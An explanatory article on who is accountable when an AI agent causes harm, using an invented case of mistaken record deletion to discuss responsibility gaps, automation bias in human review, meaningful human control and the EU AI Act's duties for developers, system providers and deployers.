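# Human accountability for the actions of AI agents, and automation bias in human oversight

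## What does it mean to hold people accountable for what an AI agent did?

An AI agent is software, built on an AI model, that carries out a task in several steps and acts on other systems as it works, for example by sending messages, paying invoices, or changing or deleting files. When an agent does damage, somebody has to explain what happened, and somebody usually has to pay. It can be hard to determine who, because one company may have trained the model, a second built the agent and a third put it to work, and often an employee approved the step that went wrong. The companies tend to count on that employee as a safeguard. But people check a machine less carefully as it proves reliable, a tendency that psychologists call automation bias, so the safeguard can weaken just as the agent takes on more work.

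### From chatbots to agents

There is no agreed definition of an agent. The Infocomm Media Development Authority (IMDA), a Singapore government body, lists common features in its *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026): agents plan, make decisions and act with some independence, over several steps, towards a goal that a user has set.

The model alone only turns an input into an output, typically text. The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes the model from the system around it. GPT-5 is a model, while ChatGPT is a system that joins several models to a chat window, web access and other parts. To make an agent, engineers add scaffolding, which is code that connects the model to tools such as a browser, a memory or a company database. The user states a goal. The model produces a plan and then a request to use a tool, the surrounding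 software carries out the request, and the result goes back to the model as input for the next step. This loop runs until the task is finished or something stops it.

A chatbot's answer has no effect until a person does something with it. *Acting with AI* (2026), a paper on liability for harm, compares two requests. When a user asks a model to draft an email, the model produces text and the user decides whether to send it. When a user tells an agent to "book the cheapest flight for my conference next week", the agent may search several airlines, compare prices, enter the payment details and complete the booking without further input. Staufer, Feng and colleagues (2026) write in *The 2025 AI Agent Index* that chatbots often cause harm through people who act on what they read, whereas agents can cause it directly.

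How much harm an agent can do depends largely on two settings, which IMDA treats separately. The first is the range of actions the agent can take, which depends on its tools and what it is permitted to do with them. For example, an agent needs write access to a database to damage it. The second is autonomy, meaning how far the agent's instructions leave the choice of steps to the model and how often a person must approve them. In *Regulating autonomous and agentic AI*, Reed, Austria and colleagues (2026) describe the human as keeping autonomy over the goal and handing over autonomy about the solution, and it is the solution that surprises people.

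Whether an action can be undone also matters. An agent that books a meeting for the wrong day can move it, but it cannot recall an email that a customer has already read or restore data it deleted without a backup.

### One agent, several companies

In an invented case, a logistics firm runs an agent that helps manage its customer database. A software vendor built the agent on a model that another company trained. The agent proposes deleting a customer's records, an employee of the firm clicks "approve", and the agent deletes them. The deletion is a mistake and causes a $100,000 loss.

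The developer is the company that trained the model, chose the training data and decided which tests the model had to pass before release. It probably knows more than anyone about how the model tends to fail, but it has never seen the logistics firm's database and may not know that the firm exists.

The vendor is the system provider. It picked the model, wrote the agent's standing instructions, connected the tools, and decided which actions would trigger an approval request (a message in which the agent asks a person for permission) and what that message would show. Reed and colleagues observe that such companies are often smaller and less technically able than developers, yet they adapt the model to the setting where the harm occurs. Other suppliers may also be involved, such as the cloud platform on which the agent runs or the maker of the connector that passes commands to the database.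 The connector's maker decides which commands the connector will accept. It can see that a delete command arrived, but usually not why.

The logistics firm is the deployer, the organisation that uses the agent under its own authority. It decided to use an agent for this job, gave it permission to delete, and chose who would review its proposals and how much time they would have. It understands better than its suppliers how much harm losing a customer file would do, but it may not know about faults that companies earlier in the chain have found. Finally, the employee is the end user, who gives the agent tasks or relies on its results. In this case, the employee also reviews the agent's proposals, based on what the screen shows.

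No one in this chain knows everything about the system, and Reed and colleagues give three reasons why a deployer may not learn of a risk. The supplier may withhold it for commercial reasons. The supplier may not know that it created the risk. Or the risk may arise only when the two companies' products work together, in which case it first appears in use. Staufer and colleagues found a real counterpart to the invented case in Breeze, a product from the software company HubSpot that businesses use to build their own agents. Breeze runs only on OpenAI's models. HubSpot cannot foresee every way its customers will use their agents, and the customers cannot inspect the underlying model. This arrangement is common. Of the 30 widely used agents that Staufer and colleagues examined at the end of 2025, nearly all depended on GPT, Claude or Gemini models, so most of the companies selling agents were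 building on models they had not made.

One organisation can also hold several of these roles. OpenAI trains the model and builds the agent for ChatGPT Agent, and a logistics firm that wrote its own agent would be both system provider and deployer. The names for the roles differ between sources, which causes confusion. According to *Regulating AI Agents* (2026), the European Union's AI Act distinguishes providers of general-purpose models, providers of AI systems, and deployers. Reed and colleagues use "deployer" for the company in the middle, here the vendor, and call the logistics firm the "user".

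### Accountability, blame and liability

"Who is responsible?" can mean who has to explain, who deserves blame, or who has to pay. English has separate words for these, but Mark Bovens points out in *Analysing and Assessing Accountability* (2007) that French, German and Japanese, among others, have no exact equivalent of "accountability".

Bovens, a Dutch professor of public administration, defines accountability as a relationship between an actor and a forum. The actor has an obligation to explain and justify its conduct, the forum can ask questions and pass judgement, and the actor may face consequences. He proposed this narrow definition because he thought English speakers used the word too loosely, until it resembled "a dustbin filled with good intentions". He wrote with European Union officials in mind, but the definition also works well for AI agents, and Nguyen, Späthe and colleagues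 (2026), among others, apply it to them in *No One to Blame*.

In this definition, the actor can be a person or an organisation. The forum can be a manager, a court, an auditor, a parliament or a journalist, and it need not have any authority over the actor's daily work. Consequences can be as formal as a fine or as informal as a ruined reputation, and the forum need not impose them itself. An ombudsman, for example, often has no power to punish but can expose a failure to others who do. Bovens insists only that consequences be possible, because otherwise the actor is merely supplying information. For the same reason, he denies that openness is enough. If the software vendor published a complete log of its agent's actions, it would be transparent, but it would become accountable only once a particular body could question it about the log and act on the answers.

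The agent itself seems unable to be the actor in Bovens's relationship. It can produce an explanation, but a language model's account of its own reasoning need not be true, as Reed and colleagues warn. The agent is even less able to fulfil the later stages of the relationship. Nguyen and colleagues note that nobody can sue an AI system, imprison it or make it feel remorse, and they hold that neither better engineering nor regulation can remove the difficulty. They may go too far in saying that nobody can sue it, since a legislature could in principle let people sue an agent and require someone to fund it, much as it lets people sue a company. That would move money to the victim, but there would still be nobody who could justify the deletion or be worse off for having caused it. Jasmin Lau, a Singapore minister, made the point in practical terms when she told Parliament in November 2026 that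 "Agents can act for us, but they cannot answer for us," as AsiaOne's *Who answers for AI agents?* (2026) reported.

Someone is morally responsible if they deserve blame or praise for what happened, even if no forum ever asks them to account for it. Before blaming someone, philosophers usually ask whether the person knew, or should have known, what was likely to happen, and whether they had enough control to prevent it. For the employee who clicked "approve", the answer depends largely on what the approval request showed. If it named the customer and warned that the deletion was permanent, the employee had both knowledge and control. If it showed a line of database code and the employee can't read code, they had control but not knowledge, though one might still ask why they approved something they couldn't understand.

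Liability is the legal duty to pay for or repair a harm. It often follows from fault, but in many legal systems even a careful employer must pay for the careless acts of its employees. Choosing to use a machine does not make its owner liable for everything the machine does. Reed and colleagues point out that, for machines and human representatives alike, liability usually depends on which risks were foreseeable and what precautions were taken against them. That test is hard to apply to unpredictable software. *Acting with AI* explains that a California statute, AB 316, bars anyone who developed, modified or used an AI system from arguing, as a standalone defence, that the system acted autonomously.

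These questions can have different answers in a single case. The logistics firm may owe its customer the full $100,000 even if nobody there did anything blameworthy. The employee may lose their job over the deletion without owing any money. An engineer at the vendor who knew that the delete tool had no undo function and said nothing may deserve more blame than the firm or the employee, but never have to explain their conduct to anyone.

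Several parties might have to answer for the lost records:

- The employee, to a manager, because the agent could not have gone ahead without the click.
- The logistics firm, to its customer and perhaps to a court. It took on the customer's business and let an agent loose on the customer's data. Inside the firm the question divides again, since one manager may have chosen the agent, another set its permissions, and a third decided that a single click was check enough.
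- The software vendor, to the logistics firm, under whatever contract they signed. The vendor designed the approval request and could have made deletions recoverable for a month.
- The supplier of the database connector, if it let through a permanent deletion that it had promised to block.
- The model's developer, to the vendor or a regulator, if the model misread the task in a way that the developer had already seen in testing and had not disclosed.

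Everyone on the list can blame someone else on it with some justification. Reed and colleagues argue that holding one party wholly responsible would make it liable for things beyond its knowledge and control. They propose that in regulated industries the organisation using the AI should remain the main responsible party, but that the law should take more account of what its suppliers contributed.

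### The person who checks

The employee's click is an example of human in the loop, an arrangement in which a person must approve, edit or reject certain actions before they take effect. It can cover every action or only a few critical ones, such as permanent deletions or payments above a set amount. Singapore's digital ministry told Parliament in May that organisations should not let irreversible or high-stakes actions go ahead without human review (MDDI, 2026).

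In a looser arrangement, the agent proceeds without asking while a person watches and can pause it or take over. This works only if the product allows it and the person is quick enough. Staufer and colleagues found that Comet, Perplexity's browser agent, gave users no easy way to intervene after making a request and before the task was finished. The loosest arrangement is an audit, in which someone examines a record of what the agent has already done. An audit can reveal a pattern of errors that no single approval would, but it comes too late to prevent the agent from deleting the records.

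Firms mix these arrangements. IMDA describes how Dayos, an automation company, sorts its internal IT requests by severity and by whether the action can be undone. The agent handles about 60% of requests, such as password resets, without an engineer, and a reviewer later audits some of them. For another 30%, the agent may diagnose the problem, but an engineer has to approve the repair. The agent may not work on the remaining 10%, which include changes to security settings.

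All of this assumes that the person checks the agent's output. Automation bias is the tendency to rely on an automated system's output instead of checking for oneself, even when there are signs that the output is wrong. MDDI's *Singapore Launches New Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026) links it to over-trust in systems that have performed reliably in the past. Automation bias leads to two kinds of mistake. An omission error is a failure to notice a problem because the system did not flag it. For example, the agent gives no warning that a customer's account is still active, and the employee doesn't think to check. A commission error is following a wrong output despite available evidence against it. For example, the employee approves the deletion even though the account is marked "active" on the same screen.

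Approval fatigue is the loss of attention that comes from answering many approval requests, most of them harmless. It can affect even a reviewer who does not trust the agent, because each new request looks like the ones before it.

IMDA treats divided responsibility and automation bias as one problem, under the heading "Make humans meaningfully accountable". It reasons that the organisations that deploy agents and the people who oversee them remain accountable for what the agents do, and that either difficulty can keep them from fulfilling that responsibility.

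## Can responsibility disappear when many people and a machine share an action?

The worry is older than AI. The political theorist Dennis Thompson raised it about governments in *Moral Responsibility of Public Officials* (1980), calling it the problem of many hands. He argued that so many officials contribute to a policy, and in such different ways, that when the policy does harm it is hard to call any one of them morally responsible.

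When many people contribute to a harm, the usual response is to blame whoever is in charge or the organisation as a whole. Thompson rejected both. The first can punish someone who could not have prevented the harm, and the second treats the official who designed a bad policy the same as the clerk who filed it. He preferred to assess the responsibility of individuals. His later *Designing Responsibility* (2017) holds a person responsible for an outcome insofar as something they did, or failed to do, was one of its causes, and they did not act in ignorance or under compulsion.

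These tests are stricter than they look, because Thompson rejects the usual excuses. Suppose the employee who approved the deletion of the customer's records says that any colleague would have clicked the same button. If that excuses the employee, it excuses every colleague too, and nobody is responsible. Thompson therefore counts an act as a cause if it would have been necessary had nobody else been ready to do the same. Ignorance also doesn't excuse someone who was negligent in not knowing. An executive need not have foreseen a particular blunder, only that blunders of that kind were likely. Thompson also recommends describing the harm narrowly. After an oil spill, it may be possible to identify who skipped the usual safety precautions on the well, even if nobody can say who caused the environmental damage.

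Thompson concedes that even after an investigator has blamed everyone who deserves it, the harm may be far larger than all their faults together. He then asks who designed the organisation and who has the job of correcting the design from now on, rather than who caused the outcome. He wants named overseers who know the organisation well and do not depend on the people they oversee. He admits that these requirements conflict, since the people who know most tend to be insiders.

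### What computers added

In 1996 the philosopher Helen Nissenbaum listed four barriers to accountability in computing, the first of which was the problem of many hands. Cooper, Laufer, Nissenbaum and colleagues revisited the list for machine learning in *Accountability in an Algorithmic Society* (2022) and found that this problem had become worse. A company that builds on a model trained elsewhere relies on the work of everyone who chose the model's data, design and tests, and some of those people used parts made by others.

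The second barrier is the "bug". Programmers have long spoken of bugs as a natural hazard for which no one is to blame. Machine learning makes this view more plausible, because even a well-made statistical model gets some cases wrong. Cooper and colleagues imagine a system for detecting skin cancer that scores 94% in testing. If it does as well in hospitals, its developers can say they expected its mistakes. If it does worse, they can call the decline a bug. The vendor of the deletion agent could likewise say that all agents make occasional mistakes, which is true but is also a reason to have made deletions reversible.

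Blaming the computer is the third. Nissenbaum compared it to blaming the bullet in a shooting, which helped cause the death but intended nothing. SmarterArticles' *The Moral Crumple Zone* (2026) quotes Simon Chesterman of the National University of Singapore on the same habit with agents: "The model recommended, the agent acted, the human shrugged." In *The Conscience Fallacy*, Singhal (2026) also finds it in talk of a model that has "gone rogue". A model can only go rogue by crossing a line that somebody drew, and people also supplied its training data, ranked its answers and wrote its guiding principles. Blaming the machine shields these people, which reverses the "moral crumple zone", Madeleine Elish's term for a person who takes the blame for a machine they barely controlled.

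The last barrier is ownership without liability. Software companies keep the rights to their products while disclaiming responsibility for them in terms that customers click through. *Accountable Agents in Software Engineering*, a 2026 analysis of terms of service, finds the same practice with agents. Under the terms it examined, whatever the agent does counts as the user's own action, no matter how much of it the agent did unprompted.

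All four barriers make it harder to find the people responsible, or easier for those people to avoid being held accountable, but they don't show that no one is responsible. Cooper and colleagues think tracing a harm back through borrowed models is a hard technical problem that engineers could solve.

### Matthias's responsibility gap

Andreas Matthias (2004) makes the stronger claim, in *The responsibility gap*, that sometimes nobody is responsible. He begins with the ordinary rule that if a machine works as its manual describes, the operator is responsible for the results, and if it doesn't, the manufacturer is. Someone who burns the house down with a normal candle is responsible for the fire, but if the candle explodes, its maker is responsible. The rule is fair because the manufacturer uses the manual to tell the operator what to expect, and so gives the operator control.

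Now take a lift that learns. Office towers already had lifts that adjusted themselves to the flow of passengers, and Matthias imagines one that strands an executive on the 34th floor for half an hour, so that he misses an expensive meeting. The manufacturer can reply that the lift had changed its own settings since installation, and that nobody could have predicted what it would do that morning. The general argument runs roughly like this:

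1. A person is responsible for an outcome only if they knew the relevant facts and had control over what happened.
2. A learning machine changes the rules it acts on while it is in use. For some of its actions, neither the maker nor the user has enough knowledge or control.
3. So neither of them is responsible for those actions.
4. Nobody else had enough control either.
5. So nobody can justly be held responsible for them.

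Matthias thinks it unrealistic to give such machines up, and therefore expects the gap to widen.

The first premise depends on how much a person has to know. The vendor in the deleted-records case could not have known that its agent would pick this customer on this day, but it surely knew that an agent with a delete tool will sometimes pick the wrong record. By Thompson's standard, that is enough. Matthias partly concedes this in a footnote, where he allows that the lift's maker might be responsible for selling such lifts without a proper warning. Requiring foresight of the exact mistake would make the premise too strong, since it would also excuse much ordinary carelessness. If foresight of the kind of mistake is enough, the vendor and the logistics firm both meet the requirement.

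The second premise only partly fits agents. A typical agent's model finishes training before the vendor connects it to anything, so it does not rewrite its own rules as the lift does. Its behaviour can still change as it accumulates instructions and memories, which Reed and colleagues call "runtime behavioural drift". So Matthias is right that its choices are hard to predict, but the firm still had some control. Although it could not control which record the agent would propose to delete, it did control whether the agent had permission to delete anything and whether there was a backup. The operators of Matthias's Mars rover, which learns to judge terrain and then drives into a hole, had no such options once it was under way.

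The fourth premise seems to fail because an employee approved the deletion. Matthias anticipated this reply. He discusses software that diagnoses lung cancer from microscope images, and considers having an expert confirm each diagnosis and take responsibility for it. He rejects the idea because engineers built the software for places that have no expert, and nobody would need the machine if every machine could have one. This may be the most important part of his paper for agents. A reviewer who investigates every proposed deletion does much of the work that the agent was supposed to save, but without investigating, the reviewer may lack the knowledge that the first premise requires.

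The deletion would leave a true responsibility gap only if the vendor had tested the agent properly and disclosed its weaknesses, the firm had kept a backup, and the employee had read an accurate request and had no reason to doubt it. The backup would also have to fail in a way that nobody could have expected. People sometimes suffer harm like that, with or without AI. Matthias describes a technician who steers a rover by radio, with a delay of 20 minutes, and loses it in a sandstorm. Nobody is to blame, and society bears the loss. He fears that learning machines will make such cases common.

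### Is there really a gap?

Some philosophers think worries about a responsibility gap are misplaced. Daniel Tigard, in his 2021 article "There is no techno-responsibility gap", regards responsibility as a flexible practice that people keep adjusting, and he thinks it can extend to new kinds of machine. A year later, Peter Königs asked those who believe in the gap to say precisely when one occurs and to explain why it would be so bad. He thinks the usual fears about the consequences are weaker than they appear.

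*Responsibility gaps and the reactive attitudes* (2023) starts from the feelings that go with blame, such as resentment. It makes little sense to resent a car for breaking down. The sensible response is what philosophers call the objective attitude, which means treating something as an object to repair or manage. The paper argues that this attitude is also the right one towards AI systems, even sophisticated ones, and that our ways of holding people responsible therefore survive intact. This argument rules out blaming the AI agent, but it does less to show that some person is always a suitable candidate for blame, which Matthias denied.

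*Responsibility Gap and Diffusion in Sequential Decision-Making Mechanisms* (2025), a mathematical study of group decisions, distinguishes a gap, where nobody is responsible for an outcome, from diffusion, where several people are. If being responsible means having had a chance to prevent the outcome, the deleted records are a case of diffusion, because the vendor, the firm and the employee could each have prevented the loss. On this test, the sceptics are right about the example. But someone who had a chance to prevent an outcome did not necessarily have a reason to, and diffusion is also dangerous because each party can wait for another to act.

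Others accept that gaps exist and look for ways to fill them. Lang, Nyholm and Blumenthal-Barby (2023), in *Responsibility Gaps and Black Box Healthcare AI*, propose that the people involved with opaque medical AI should voluntarily take on some responsibility for its errors, even when they are not strictly to blame. Decent people often do this already. For example, a driver who hits a child through no fault of their own will not usually disclaim all responsibility because they were within the speed limit. It is less certain that companies would volunteer, since their terms of service often disclaim liability.

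### Can the firm itself be responsible?

Matthias looks for a responsible person and may have overlooked the company. The philosopher Philip Pettit has argued that an organisation can be responsible for something even when none of its members is. Braham and van Hees (2009), in *An Anatomy of Moral Responsibility*, call this a "problem of no hands". This can happen through an ordinary vote.

Suppose three managers at the logistics firm must decide whether the agent may delete records after a single click. They agree to allow it if a majority thinks the agent is accurate enough, a majority thinks the backups work, and a majority thinks reviewers have time to check.

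| | Accurate enough? | Backups work? | Time to check? | Would allow it? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Manager A | Yes | Yes | No | No |
| Manager B | Yes | No | Yes | No |
| Manager C | No | Yes | Yes | No |
| Majority | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |

Each question gets two votes out of three, so under the rule the firm allows single-click deletion. Yet every manager was against it. If each voted honestly, the firm arguably made a bad decision that no manager made.

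Braham and van Hees think people reach conclusions like this too quickly, and the example gives their view some support. The managers chose the voting rule. When they saw the result, any of them could have pointed out that nobody in the room agreed with it. It would be fair to blame them for keeping quiet, even if not for how they voted.

Holding the firm responsible has practical advantages either way, because the firm has the money to compensate the customer and the power to change its procedures. Thompson sees no need to settle whether a company is a moral agent before fining it, but he objects to holding only the company responsible. Individuals ultimately bear the cost of a penalty, and a particular manager will have to withdraw the agent's permission to delete.

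### What remains after the firm has paid

Even if the firm pays its customer the full $100,000, questions of responsibility can remain, because liability is only one part of responsibility, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Computing and Moral Responsibility* points out. Santoni de Sio and Mecacci (2021) list the other parts in *Four Responsibility Gaps with Artificial Intelligence*. They accept that bureaucracies produced responsibility gaps long before machines could learn, but they think the sceptics have looked at only one kind of gap.

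A culpability gap arises when everyone involved has a legitimate excuse and nobody deserves blame. Compensating the victim closes part of the gap, because compensation is one purpose of finding a culprit. Blaming someone also acknowledges that the victim was wronged and gives people a reason to take more care. If the loss was a pure accident, little is left to address once the customer has the money, but if an engineer at the vendor knew about the missing undo function and kept quiet, the money doesn't address that wrongdoing.

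The next gap is in moral accountability, by which Santoni de Sio and Mecacci mean being able to give other people one's reasons. A doctor who relies on an opaque system may be unable to tell a patient why she reached her diagnosis. SmarterArticles describes an interview study of 16 American workers by Christine Lee, Bilge Mutlu and Min Kyung Lee, which found something similar in finance. When a system approved or refused a loan, employees had to explain the decision to the customer, sometimes with little idea of how the system had reached it. The interviewers chose contrasting cases, so the study cannot show how common this is. Compensation does not close this gap. The customer whose records vanished may be paid and still not know why it happened, and a firm that settles quickly may never find out either.

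The public accountability gap concerns government, because public bodies owe citizens an explanation for their decisions. AI can move the real choices to technical staff and private contractors, whose work is harder to scrutinise. Although the gap would not arise for the logistics firm's customer, it would arise if a city used the same agent to close benefit claims. Even if the city compensated one claimant, the council and voters would still not know what rule the agent had applied to all the others.

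Finally, active responsibility is the duty to prevent harm. A gap in it opens when the people who design or use a system do not realise they have this duty, or lack the means or motivation to carry it out. MIT Sloan Management Review's *How AI Skews Our Sense of Responsibility* refers to growing evidence that AI weakens users' sense of responsibility for the consequences of decisions. Having to pay for harm could make firms more careful or less. A firm that has just lost $100,000 has a good reason to restrict its agent. But if it is insured, or if the agent saves it several times that sum each year, it may decide to tolerate the occasional loss of a customer file.

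So all four gaps can remain after the payment, although the first may shrink to almost nothing. This is also the best reply to the sceptics. They may well be right that someone is nearly always culpable, but the customer would still not have an explanation.

### Meaningful human control

Santoni de Sio and Mecacci think that more law or better technology alone won't close these gaps. They turn to meaningful human control, an idea from the debate over autonomous weapons. The idea has since spread. Reed and colleagues, for example, quote a concern from a review for Britain's financial regulator that responsible individuals may be unable to exercise such control over AI. The phrase can mean almost anything, and in 2018 Filippo Santoni de Sio and Jeroen van den Hoven tried to define it with two conditions.

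The first is tracking, which requires the system's behaviour to respond to the reasons that matter to the relevant people and to the facts that bear on those reasons. The logistics firm has reasons not to delete a customer's record if the customer still has an open order or a court may want to see the file. An agent under meaningful control would propose different deletions when those facts changed. The firm can test this by marking an account "active" after the agent has proposed to delete its record, then running the agent again. If the agent still proposes the deletion, it isn't tracking the firm's reasons. Before any of this, someone at the firm has to work out its reasons, which must include the customer's interests as well as the cost of storage, and put them where the agent can use them.

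The second condition, tracing, requires that at least one person involved in designing or using the system understands both what it can do and that others may rightly hold them responsible for its effects. An employee who cannot read the code they are approving does not satisfy this condition, even if a form names them as responsible. A manager might, if the firm has told them how the agent tends to fail and given them the authority to restrict it.

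Neither condition requires a human to approve each action. An agent that deletes records without asking could satisfy both if it responds to the right facts and a well-informed manager set its limits, and an agent that asks permission every time could still fail both. This makes the theory more useful to a deployer than a rule that a human must approve everything. It is less helpful when reasons conflict. If the firm wants old records deleted and the customer wants them kept, somebody must still decide whose reasons the agent ought to track, because the theory does not settle that question.

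### When the steps are automated too

The example so far has one agent and one approval. In many firms, an agent's output goes to another agent, and a person sees the result only at the end, if at all. According to SmarterArticles, a 2026 paper in *Digital Society* offers a conceptual framework in which moral responsibility is gradually lost across the steps of such a workflow. The paper calls this a "responsibility cascade".

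Responsibility could disappear in a sequence like this one. One agent searches the billing system and lists customers who have had no invoice for a year. A second agent labels those customers "inactive". A third proposes deleting inactive customers, and an employee approves the batch. But one of those customers pays every two years. The first list was accurate, and the third agent followed the firm's policy. The mistake was treating "no invoice for a year" as "inactive", and perhaps no one ever decided that these meant the same thing. If clerks had done this work, one of them might have recognised the customer's name and asked.

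*Agents of Chaos* (2026) reaches a similar conclusion about agents that trigger one another's actions, and leaves open whether the owner, the user who started the chain or the organisation that deployed it should be responsible. *The Responsibility Vacuum* (2026) explains why having a person approve the agents' decisions may not help. It compares how fast agents produce decisions with how fast people can verify them. If a reviewer needs four minutes to check a deletion, they can check 120 in an eight-hour day. If the agents propose 960, the reviewer has thirty seconds for each. Long before the number gets that high, the reviewer has to rely on substitutes for understanding, such as a note that the automated tests passed. They still have the authority to give the approval the firm requires, but lack the capacity to know what they are approving.

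These accounts describe how responsibility could get lost, and the cascade in particular needs cases to support it. Responsibility may not have disappeared, either. *Accountable Agents in Software Engineering* suggests dividing it by stage, so that starting a task, approving the plan, carrying it out and releasing the result each have someone assigned from the outset. That would help with mistakes inside a stage, but the two-year customer was lost between stages, so Thompson's question about design fits that case better. Somebody connected the three agents, and somebody at the firm let them run without assigning anyone to check that "inactive" meant the same thing throughout.

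## Which duties fall on developers, deployers and users before anything goes wrong?

The agents deleted the two-year customer because nobody had the job of checking what "inactive" meant. Laws, guidelines and contracts can assign such jobs in advance. A sensible principle is that whoever knows of a risk should have to disclose it, and whoever can reduce it should have to do so.

The best-known binding rules are in the European Union's AI Act, which entered into force in August 2024. In July 2026 the EU postponed the Act's main duties on human oversight to December 2027 for some systems and August 2028 for others. Singapore has a voluntary framework written specifically for agents, which goes into more detail about who should do what inside a firm.

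### The AI Act and its timetable

Duties under the Act depend mainly on what a system is for. The European Commission's overview, *AI Act*, lists nine banned practices, such as social scoring, and a group of "high-risk" uses that could seriously harm people's health, safety or fundamental rights. Sorting job applications, scoring exams and deciding who gets a loan are high-risk. Most of the Act's duties apply only to high-risk systems, which make up 5–15% of AI systems on the EU market, according to a Commission estimate cited in *Automation Bias in the AI Act* (Laux and Ruschemeier, 2025).

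The agent that deleted the customer's records would probably not be high-risk, since tidying a customer database is not on the list. But suppose the logistics firm also uses an agent to rank people who apply to be drivers. Recruitment is on the list, so that agent is high-risk, and everyone behind it will have more duties.

In the Act, "provider" can mean either the developer, which provides the model, or the vendor, which provides the AI system built on it.

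The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) amended the Act and set the current dates.

| Duty | Who has it | Applies from |
|---|---|---|
| Avoid the banned practices | Anyone who supplies or uses AI | 2 February 2025; for the newest ban, on AI that makes non-consensual intimate images or child abuse material, 2 December 2026 |
| Support the AI literacy of staff | System providers and deployers | 2 February 2025, in a weaker form since July 2026 |
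| Document general-purpose models and inform the companies that build on them | Developers | 2 August 2025 |
| Tell people about certain uses of AI, and mark AI-generated content | System providers and deployers | 2 August 2026, with four extra months for older systems to add the marking |
| Design high-risk systems for oversight, and assign competent people to oversee them | System providers and deployers | 2 December 2027 for listed uses such as recruitment; 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products such as medical devices |

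The EU's stated reason for the postponement was that the technical standards that would tell companies how to comply were not ready, and neither were many of the national authorities. High-risk systems that are on the market before the new dates are also exempt unless their design changes significantly afterwards, so a vendor that keeps rebuilding its agent may soon lose the exemption. Systems meant for public authorities must comply by August 2030 in any case.

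Until December 2027, the logistics firm has no duty under the Act to put a competent person in charge of its hiring agent, but data protection and employment law still apply.

The literacy duty covers both of the firm's agents today, but it has become easier to meet. Companies originally had to ensure their staff knew enough about AI. Now they must "take measures to support" that knowledge, but need not "guarantee any specific level of AI literacy". If the employee who approved the deletion could not read database code, the firm would have to show it had offered suitable training, but not that the training had worked. The amending regulation gives the burden on small companies as the reason for the change.

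### The developer's duties

The rules for general-purpose models have applied since August 2025, and the amendments did not change their substance, according to Modulos, a company that sells compliance software. *Regulating AI Agents* explains that the rules require a developer to keep technical documentation and to give the companies that build on its model the information they need to comply with the Act. Developers of the most capable models, which the Act treats as carrying "systemic risk", must also assess and reduce that risk and report serious incidents.

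A voluntary code of practice, published in July 2025, fills in the details. Developers can rely on it to show that they are meeting their duties if the Commission has judged it adequate. However, the amending regulation notes that following the code creates no legal presumption that they comply. Twenty-four developers have signed it, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, but Meta has refused.

The code is more relevant to agents than the Act itself. Developers who follow it test a model with tools attached and over a series of actions, not only on single questions. They must always examine four dangers: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; loss of control; cyberattacks; and harmful manipulation. If a risk is unacceptable, they must restrict the model or hold it back.

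That list does not include everyday mistakes such as deleting the wrong customer or ranking a good driver last. For these, the developer's main duty is to inform the vendor, and *Regulating AI Agents* finds that the disclosure rules require too little information for a vendor that has to build proper oversight. More disclosure would help only up to a point, because the developer cannot foresee every risk that arises once a vendor connects the model to particular tools. Other problems are easier to solve in the model. If a model tends to repeat private information from its training data, it makes more sense for the developer to fix this than for each vendor to build a filter.

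### The system provider: designing for oversight

Under *Article 14*, as the European Commission publishes it, a provider must design a high-risk system so that it can be "effectively overseen by natural persons" while in use. The provider can build safeguards into the system, specify safeguards for the deployer to put in place, or do both. The people who oversee the system must be able to do five things, "as appropriate and proportionate". For the agent that ranks drivers, they might look like this:

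- Understand what the system can and cannot do, and notice when it malfunctions. A recruiter should know, for example, that the agent tends to misjudge unusual careers. IMDA reports that X0PA, a company that sells recruitment agents, trains its customers to watch for this.
- Interpret the output correctly. If the agent gives an applicant 62 out of 100, the recruiter needs to know what the number measures.
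- Disregard, override or reverse the output, for instance by putting a rejected applicant back on the shortlist.
- Stop the system safely, preferably before it has emailed the rejections.
- Stay alert to their own habit of trusting the output too readily, which the article calls "automation bias".

Laux and Ruschemeier believe the last item makes this the first EU law to name a cognitive bias, and they found little in the legislative history to explain why it names only this one. They worry that vendors will try to meet the duty by just putting a warning on the screen. They think the article should require measures that make over-reliance less likely.

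They also think the duty falls on the wrong company, or at least on too few. The vendor controls the screen and the instructions, but automation bias also depends on workload, training and working conditions. The deployer controls those, yet Article 14 gives it no duty to address the bias. This seems right, because even if the vendor designed an excellent screen, the logistics firm could still give one tired recruiter far too many applications to review.

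Vendors might also make an agent cast doubt on its own rankings so often that recruiters start rejecting good rankings, which would harm both the firm and the applicants. And the duty will be hard to enforce, because to prove that a recruiter relied on the agent too much, a regulator would need to know what an unbiased recruiter would have decided, and in hiring there is often no agreed right answer.

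### The deployer: competent people with authority

The European Commission's text of *Article 26* requires the deployer to assign oversight to people with "the necessary competence, training and authority, as well as the necessary support". These are separate requirements. A recruiter with 20 years of experience is competent but may not have been trained in how the agent goes wrong. A well-trained recruiter who needs a manager's permission to overrule the agent lacks authority.

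"Support" is the vaguest of them and may be the most important, since it could reasonably include time. If checking one ranking properly takes four minutes and the agent ranks 960 applicants a day, the checking takes 64 hours a day, which is the work of eight full-time recruiters. A firm that employs one recruiter for the job has arguably broken the rule, although the article sets no number. According to IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, companies tend to point to an organisation chart and assume that it satisfies the requirement.

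The deployer's other duties are more concrete. The logistics firm will have to:

- follow the vendor's instructions for use;
- make sure that any data it feeds the agent is relevant and representative;
- monitor the agent and, if it appears to pose a risk, stop using it and tell the vendor and the authorities;
- keep the agent's logs for at least six months, where it controls them;
- tell its workers and their representatives before it uses such a system on them;
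- tell applicants that a high-risk system is helping to decide about them.

*Regulating AI Agents* argues that vendors must specify oversight measures but that nothing clearly obliges deployers to carry them out. That may be too pessimistic. Article 26 leaves deployers free to organise their resources "for the purpose of implementing the human oversight measures indicated by the provider", which suggests that its drafters assumed deployers would implement them. Still, a duty that regulators have to infer from a clause that gives deployers discretion is weaker than one stated explicitly.

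All these duties belong to the firm. Neither article gives the recruiter who clicks "approve" a legal duty of their own.

### When a deployer becomes a provider

A company can take on a provider's duties without writing any software. Under *Article 25* in the European Commission's text, this happens if the company puts its own name or trademark on a high-risk system, substantially modifies one, or changes the purpose of an ordinary system so that the system becomes high-risk.

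The logistics firm could easily do the last of these. Suppose that instead of buying a hiring agent, it told the vendor's database agent to rank job applications, since these are also records in a database. The firm would then be the provider of a high-risk system. It would have to make sure that people can oversee the agent effectively, and meet the Act's other requirements for providers, for software that it did not build and may not understand.

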